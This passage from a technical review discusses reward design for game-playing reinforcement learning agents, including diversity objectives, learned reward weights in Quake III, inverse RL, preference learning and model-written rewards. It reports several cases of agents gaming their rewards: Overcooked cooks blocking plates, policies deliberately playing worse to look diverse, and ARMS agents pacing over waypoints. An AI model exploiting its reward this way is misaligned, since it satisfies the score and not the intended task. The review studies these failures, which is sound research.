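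Another experiment suggests that the puzzles were hard mainly because the program lacked practice in positions that self-play never reached. A quickly trained AlphaZero solved 3.64% of a set of positions designed to fool computers. When Zahavy and colleagues kept the same reward but let it start practice games from those positions, without giving it the answers, it solved 96.23%.

Diversity seems to shrink as play improves. Across 3,233 openings, the team's players chose an average of 2.45 different moves between them when each searched 400 continuations, as in training, but 1.65 when each searched 100,000. Perhaps strong play leaves fewer good options, or perhaps the players learned to differ only at the search length used in training. If the first explanation is right, some of the narrowness in expert game-playing agents is a result of playing well.

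### Paying an agent to play badly

Playing worse can be the easiest way to earn a reward for playing differently. *Adversarial diversity*, a method for cooperative games, trains policies to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, in order to find incompatible strategies. But a policy can also score badly with another by not cooperating, even when their strategies are compatible.

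*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found this in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Policies trained with adversarial diversity scored 240 with copies of themselves and 1.25 with each other. The second score was low because the cooks stood in front of the plates to stop their partner from finishing a dish, so it did not show that their strategies were very different.

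To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues require every policy to be a best reply to at least one possible partner. They give each agent a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The agent tries only to score well with its manipulator, while the manipulator adjusts its own play so that the agent learns a different policy from the other agents. They discard the manipulators after training.

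With this constraint, policies scored 240 both with their own copies and with each other. The small kitchen apparently left little room for different strategies. In a game about collecting matching coins, by contrast, the method produced policies that each preferred a different colour. When two of these policies played together, they began with different colours and then adapted to earn at least part of the reward.

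The method can also find weaknesses using partners that don't sabotage the game. An ordinary *Overcooked* agent had learned to move clockwise around the kitchen and scored 240 with a copy of itself. The method found a partner that moved anticlockwise, a sensible habit, and together they scored only 4.6.

The constraint changes nothing between opponents, because hurting the other side is already the best reply. The danger in an arena game is that a hero might earn a bonus for playing differently by leaving its teammates to lose a fight.

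Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, met a similar problem in their mathematics. Their objective adds up the quality fᵢ of each policy and subtracts a penalty for each pair that behaves alike:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

where the second sum runs over all pairs, bᵢ describes the behaviour of policy i in numbers, and ℓ sets how close two policies must be to count as alike. Two identical policies with a quality of 100 give a total of 100, so the second adds nothing. If they behave very differently, the total approaches 200.

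With four identical policies, however, each one can raise the total by getting worse, because the penalties it causes shrink faster than its contribution. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this could make training extremely unstable, and that policies had trouble recovering. The version that worked always gives full weight to doing the task well and limits the pressure to be different. On Atari games, its policies were about as good as those from ordinary training and much more diverse.

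### Who chooses the distance, and what it costs

In most of these methods, people no longer specify how to win, but they still decide what makes two strategies different. Hedayatian and colleagues leave the user to choose how behaviour is described. Zahavy and colleagues described it by piece positions, and Fu and colleagues by counts of passing routes. Du and colleagues' macro-goals describe play in *Honor of Kings* by regions, monsters and shares of gold.

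The second opinion does less harm than the first because it does not favour any particular strategy, but it can still keep training from finding the strategies that matter. If a designer describes arena play by which hero goes to which lane, for example, training may produce a dozen different lane arrangements in which the heroes always gather gold first and fight later.

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) rely more on human categories. They argue that measures of behaviour can count two versions of one strategy as different, so they ask a language model to describe distinct ways of playing and then write a program for each. In four test games, agents that practised with these programs cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with other population methods. But a language model learns about strategy largely from what people have written, so it probably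 describes strategies that people already have names for. This helps agents work with people but is less useful for finding strategies that people have missed.

The other limit is computing resources. Training policies together means comparing every pair, so four policies need six comparisons and ten need 45. In Fu and colleagues' football tests with full teams, training four policies together needed more memory than their graphics card had. Sequential training avoids this but takes longer, since each policy must wait for the previous one to finish. Ten *Dota 2* policies, each trained with as much computation as OpenAI's Rerun, would need about 1,500 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice what OpenAI Five had used when it beat the world champions. A shared network like AZ_db's would need much less computation if the players could share one fixed total of training games, as they did in chess.

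## Rewards that are learned rather than written by hand

A designer can also let an algorithm choose the bonuses. Whether this removes human convention from the reward depends on what the algorithm fits the reward to. If it keeps the bonuses that lead to the most wins, a bonus for gold lasts only as long as it helps the agent win. But the reward can favor the prevailing strategy again if the algorithm fits it to what people do or approve of.

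### Adjusting the reward to win more games

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as a problem with its own best answer. They separated the reward an agent learns from and its *fitness*, which measures how well it actually did, much as reproductive success does for an animal. The optimal reward R* is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness:

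R* = argmax E[F(h_R)]

Here h_R is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward R, and F is the fitness of that history.

Fitness can be a poor reward to learn from. Hunger, for example, prompts an animal to eat long before starvation would affect how many young it has. Singh and colleagues found that many other rewards outperformed the task's own, even in simple problems.

Finding such a reward takes two loops. The inner loop trains the agent with the current reward, and the outer loop measures how often the agent wins and adjusts the reward. In the invented arena game, an agent trained with a bonus weight of 1 wins 55% of its games, and one trained with a weight of 0.1 wins 65%. An outer loop that compared the two would keep the smaller weight.

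### Learned event weights in capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) ran both loops at once to train agents to play capture the flag in *Quake III Arena*, a shooting game. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base.

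The learned reward covers 13 events. The game's own scoreboard gives points for six of them.

| Event | Scoreboard points | Sign of the learned reward at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate capturing it | 5 | + |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| Tagging another opponent, picking up the flag, or returning one's own | 1 each | + |
| A teammate picking up or returning a flag | 0 | + |
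| Being tagged, with or without the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents capturing, picking up or returning a flag | 0 | − |

Each of 30 agents had its own set of weights, which started with these signs and random sizes between 0.1 and 10. The agents played with and against one another. At intervals, the system paired each agent with another and estimated the first agent's chance of beating the second. If the chance was too low, the first agent copied the second's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent played 1,000 games before it could change again, which gave the new reward time to affect its play.

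The reward weights shifted as the agents improved, which fixed weights could not have done. Early in training, picking up the enemy flag earned a large reward. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. The agents also defended their own base more often towards the end of training.

Jaderberg and colleagues also compared the agents' habits with those of human players. They sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 kinds of behaviour and counted how often each kind occurred. The agents, whose reward was fitted to winning, resembled people most after 200,000 games, then became less like them as training continued to 450,000. The comparison can't show whether the changing reward or the agents' growing skill caused this.

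### What the learned weights added

To measure the benefit of learned rewards, Jaderberg and colleagues trained a second population with the same network and method of choosing opponents, but with the scoreboard points as a fixed reward. They tested both populations in a version of the game with no opponents, where two teammates fetch as many flags as they can. Agents with the fixed reward scored 14 flags a match, and agents with learned rewards scored 23. Adding a memory that works at two speeds raised this to 37.

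The jump from 14 to 23 is good evidence that the learned reward helped the agents move around and cooperate, but it is little evidence about their strategy because there were no opponents. In the full game, the complete agent rated well above strong human players, while the best agent with a fixed reward levelled off below them. That gap includes the effect of the two-speed memory as well as that of the learned reward.

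The fixed reward was also a weak baseline. It came from Quake's scoreboard, which was designed to score players and assigns no value to seven of the 13 events that the learned reward could use from the start. For example, it has no penalty for letting the enemy capture a flag. A fairer test would give all 13 events sensible fixed weights and then check whether learning the weights still helped.

Jaderberg and colleagues report that agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. This is weak evidence against win-only rewards because the training heavily discounted future rewards. The agents made 15 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward's value halved with every 4.6 seconds of delay. At the start of a five-minute game, the result counted for less than a billionth of a billionth of its full value. OpenAI's win-only *Dota 2* agent, which discounted future rewards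 much more slowly, did learn to play.

### The menu still comes from people

The outer loop set how much each event was worth, but people chose the events and decided which were good or bad. Raising or lowering a weight by 20% can never change its sign or bring it to zero. The agents could therefore never earn a reward for being tagged, even though being tagged might sometimes get a player far from home back to defend sooner. They might still have learned to get tagged on purpose if the penalty was small and doing so won games, but a weight takes 11 cuts of 20% in a row to fall below a tenth of its starting value.

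Agents with learned reward weights still had habits that people could exploit on a familiar map. Two professional games testers practised against a pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours they could win consistently, by studying the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating their own captures to avoid those routes. When every game used a new map, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

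The outer loop can itself reduce the variety of strategies in a population. Copying a successful agent spreads its strategy along with its reward, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping agents diverse as a limitation of their method. They also call the outer loop greedy, because it favours agents that win soon. A reward that leads to a better strategy only after a long period of weaker play may not survive.

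### Following the gradient

Random changes are a slow way to search when a reward has thousands of adjustable numbers. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, calculate which way to change them. If θ stands for the numbers in the policy and η for those in the learned bonus, the two updates are

θ′ = θ + α ∂J_total/∂θ

η′ = η + β (∂J_task/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η)

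J_total is the expected return with the bonus included, J_task is the return from the task's own reward, and α and β set the size of each step. The first line is ordinary training. The second calculates how a slightly different bonus would have changed the updated policy, and whether that policy would have done better at the task. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, so their results don't show how well it works against opponents that learn.

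The invented arena game shows both the appeal of this method and a weakness. Let p be the share of games in which the agent follows the alternative plan, which gives up gold to attack towers and wins more often. A larger gold bonus pushes the agent away from that plan, so the second update correctly lowers the weight w. But the size of the correction is proportional to

[p(1 − p)]²

The earlier calculation for fading bonuses contained p(1 − p) once. It appears twice here because the bonus has to change the policy before the policy can change the win rate. An agent that tries the alternative in one game out of 1,000 therefore gets a correction more than 60,000 times smaller than one that tries it in half its games. With fading bonuses, the factor was 250. The method can correct a harmful bonus only while the agent still sometimes plays the strategy the bonus discourages. A population that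 starts with very different weights has a better chance, because some of its agents may favour the alternative from the start.

### Learning a reward from rankings

*ARMS*, a method for several agents that learn at once, turns late rewards into earlier ones by ranking stretches of play. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, store short segments of play and compare them in pairs by how much task reward each earned. They then train a network to assign rewards to individual actions so that the better segment gets the higher total. If the network gives two segments totals of A and B, its probability that the first is better is

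P = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, P is 0.73. Training raises P when the first segment actually earned more. The agents then learn from the network's rewards instead of the original ones, and their play produces new segments for the next round of training.

Abboud and Gal prove that the new reward leaves a game's equilibria unchanged if it ranks all possible courses of play in exactly the same order as the original reward and nothing in the game depends on chance. If the original reward is for winning alone, it ranks all wins equally. To have the same ranking, the new reward must also treat all wins equally, whether the team won by gathering gold or by attacking towers, so it cannot favour the conventional plan.

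Chance matters because the order of outcomes does not fix the distances between them. Suppose a win, a draw and a loss are worth 1, 0 and −1 under the original reward, and 1, 0.9 and −1 under the learned one, so the order is the same. A risky plan that wins 60% of games and loses the rest averages 0.2 under both rewards, which is better than a certain draw under the original reward but worse under the learned one. Opponents who mix their strategies also introduce chance.

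The method also only approximates the required order, because it compares segments of 16 steps, some of which contain no task reward. Abboud and Gal tested it on a cooperative task without opponents, in which 8 to 32 agents walk across a grid to a series of goals without colliding. The original reward gave 0.01 for each goal reached, but they withheld it and gave the accumulated total every 20 steps to make learning harder.

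In training with 16 agents, those using ARMS collected 2,156 points of the original reward, compared with 1,307 for agents given a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the goal and 1,213 for agents given no bonus. But the 16 ARMS agents together reached only about one goal every two episodes of 256 steps, because they had learned to step back and forth over waypoints.

More exploration raised this to about eight goals an episode. Abboud and Gal do not give the same figure for the other methods, so the size of ARMS's advantage at the real task is unclear. They do report that on 50 new maps with 32 agents, ARMS had 4.3 collisions a step, compared with 6.6 for the potential-based bonus and 7.8 for no bonus.

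Abboud and Gal explain the stepping back and forth as a feedback loop. The agents kept repeating a narrow set of movements, so the reward network got little data on other movements and could not learn what they were worth. Its rewards then reinforced the same movements. Self-play can narrow an agent's experience in a similar way, but here the reward narrows too. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of rewards that change during training. He describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

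### Fitting the reward to human play

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain recorded play. Many rewards could explain the same games, so the algorithm needs a further assumption. A common one is that people follow a course of play with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. For a single choice between plans, each plan's R is then the logarithm of how often people choose it, plus a constant.

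In the earlier *Diplomacy* calculation, people used the three plans in 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of games. The fitted reward for the most common plan is 0.85 points higher than for the second and 6.55 points higher than for the rare one, although the rare plan was the best of the three. The fitted reward is low whether people avoid a plan because it loses, because it is hard to carry out, or because few of them have thought of it.

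AlphaStar was rewarded for following human games and penalised for departing from them, but it also received a reward for winning, which could outweigh both. A reward fitted only to human play includes no separate reward for winning. An agent that maximises it may even play with less variety than the people in the records, because the ordinary plan has the highest score and the agent can choose it every time.

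Human convention can also enter a reward when people choose which behaviour to encourage. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extract rules from recordings of trained agents and keep a few that agree with human knowledge. One rule for a small *StarCraft* battle makes a soldier likely to move away when its health falls below 15. During training, an agent loses reward in proportion to how far its action preferences are from those of the rules.

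Wu and colleagues report better results than with several other methods, and such rules are probably useful when rewards are rare. But their selection method would discard even a rule that worked well if it looked wrong to them. The penalty is also not potential-based, so it can change which strategy is best.

### Fitting the reward to human judgement

In *preference learning*, people compare examples of play instead of demonstrating it. Abboud and Gal describe a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent produces pairs of trajectories, a person says which is better, and a network learns a reward from the answers. The method turns totals into probabilities with the same formula as ARMS. The only difference is that ARMS ranks play by the task's own reward instead of a person's opinion.

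This approach allows an agent to learn something that people can recognise but not perform, so in principle it could reward a strategy no human has used. But the judge would have to recognise that the strategy was good, and to most players good play looks like the prevailing strategy.

Even a slight preference for familiar play can decide which strategy the agent learns. Suppose a judge compares whole matches of the invented arena game. When two matches differ only in the result, the judge picks the win 90% of the time, so the formula assigns a win ln 9, or about 2.2 points. The alternative plan wins ten percentage points more often, so it earns an average of 0.22 points more from winning. If the judge also prefers a conventional match to a strange one with the same result more than 55.5% of the time, the formula assigns familiarity more than 0.22 points, and the conventional plan gets the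 higher reward.

Short clips would probably make the problem worse. Most end long before anyone has won, so the judge has to rely mostly on whether the play looks sensible.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a bias of this kind in human preferences between language models' answers. Among equally correct answers, people tended to prefer the one that was more probable under a model trained only to predict text. The researchers call this *typicality bias* and show how it can make a model's answers less varied. When two answers are equally good, training on such preferences raises their original probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them. With a power of 5, a 60–40 split becomes 88–12. These results come from text, so they do not establish how large the bias is among people who judge games. To test this, researchers could ask experienced players to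 choose between clips that led to equally good results, and measure how typical each clip is with a network trained on human matches.

### Asking a model to write the reward

Language models can also write rewards as computer code. An early system, *Eureka* (2023), gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the code of the simulated environment, and GPT-4 wrote several possible rewards. Eureka trained an agent on each one, scored the agents on the task, then returned the results to GPT-4 and asked for improvements. After several rounds, its rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, most of them in simulated robotics.

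This is another two-level scheme, but a language model proposes the changes to the reward, whereas in the capture the flag work they were random. The score used in the outer loop limits how much conventional ideas about play can shape the final reward. If that score is the win rate, a model that keeps suggesting bonuses for gold slows the search, but an unusual reward that leads agents to win more games will still score higher once the model proposes it.

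*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applies this approach to a racing game. A language model writes rewards from the designer's text description of the desired driving. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, then helps compare the resulting agents, and people also give feedback. Lap time is an objective measure that would reveal a reward that keeps cars to a slow line. But when a model or a person compares driving by how it looks, the comparison can favor conventional driving, as the proposed reward can.

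### Common sense as a potential

In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents play football in line with human common sense. Their agents controlled all 11 players of one team in a football simulation and earned a reward only for goals. To add feedback before a goal was scored, Ma and colleagues drew each game state as a diagram of the pitch. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, then measured how well the diagram matched a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack."

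The match was used as the potential in a potential-based bonus. Every 50 rounds of training, a second model was given a replay and chose the next sentence from seven that the researchers had written. In one example, after a period of encouraging attack, it chose a sentence about working on the team's formation.

This method won more games against the harder scripted opponent than four alternatives did. Agents trained by some of the other methods had settled on a plan in which one player dribbled towards the goal while the rest wandered to the edges of the pitch. Human common sense helped agents leave a poor strategy, much as potential-based bonuses helped the 2025 *Generals.io* agent. One alternative also used human knowledge, a potential based on how dangerous each part of the pitch was in the 2018 World Cup, but its results levelled off as well. The new method also won most often against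 the easier opponent in the end, but it learned more slowly there than most of the others.

The choice of sentence changed how the agents played. When Ma and colleagues used a single sentence throughout, one about attacking led to more shots, and one about dribbling led to more passes. As with the different potentials in *Generals.io*, this happened even though such bonuses cancel out over a game. A bonus weight of 0.5 worked better than 0.1, and a weight of 1 led to a low win rate.

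In a popular game, rewards from language and vision models seem likely to favour the strategy people have written about most, since the models learn from guides, forums and match reports that mostly describe the prevailing strategy. None of these projects tested this. Ma and colleagues counted resemblance to ordinary football as a success, and the opponents followed a script, so the experiment could not reveal a stronger strategy that did not resemble ordinary football.

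A direct test would change the rules of a well-known game so that an unfamiliar strategy became the strongest. Researchers could give a model the new rules, train agents on the rewards it wrote, and see whether the agents found the new strategy or kept to the old one. Comparing them with a second group, trained on the same game with its names and pictures disguised, would show how much the model had relied on what people write about the original.
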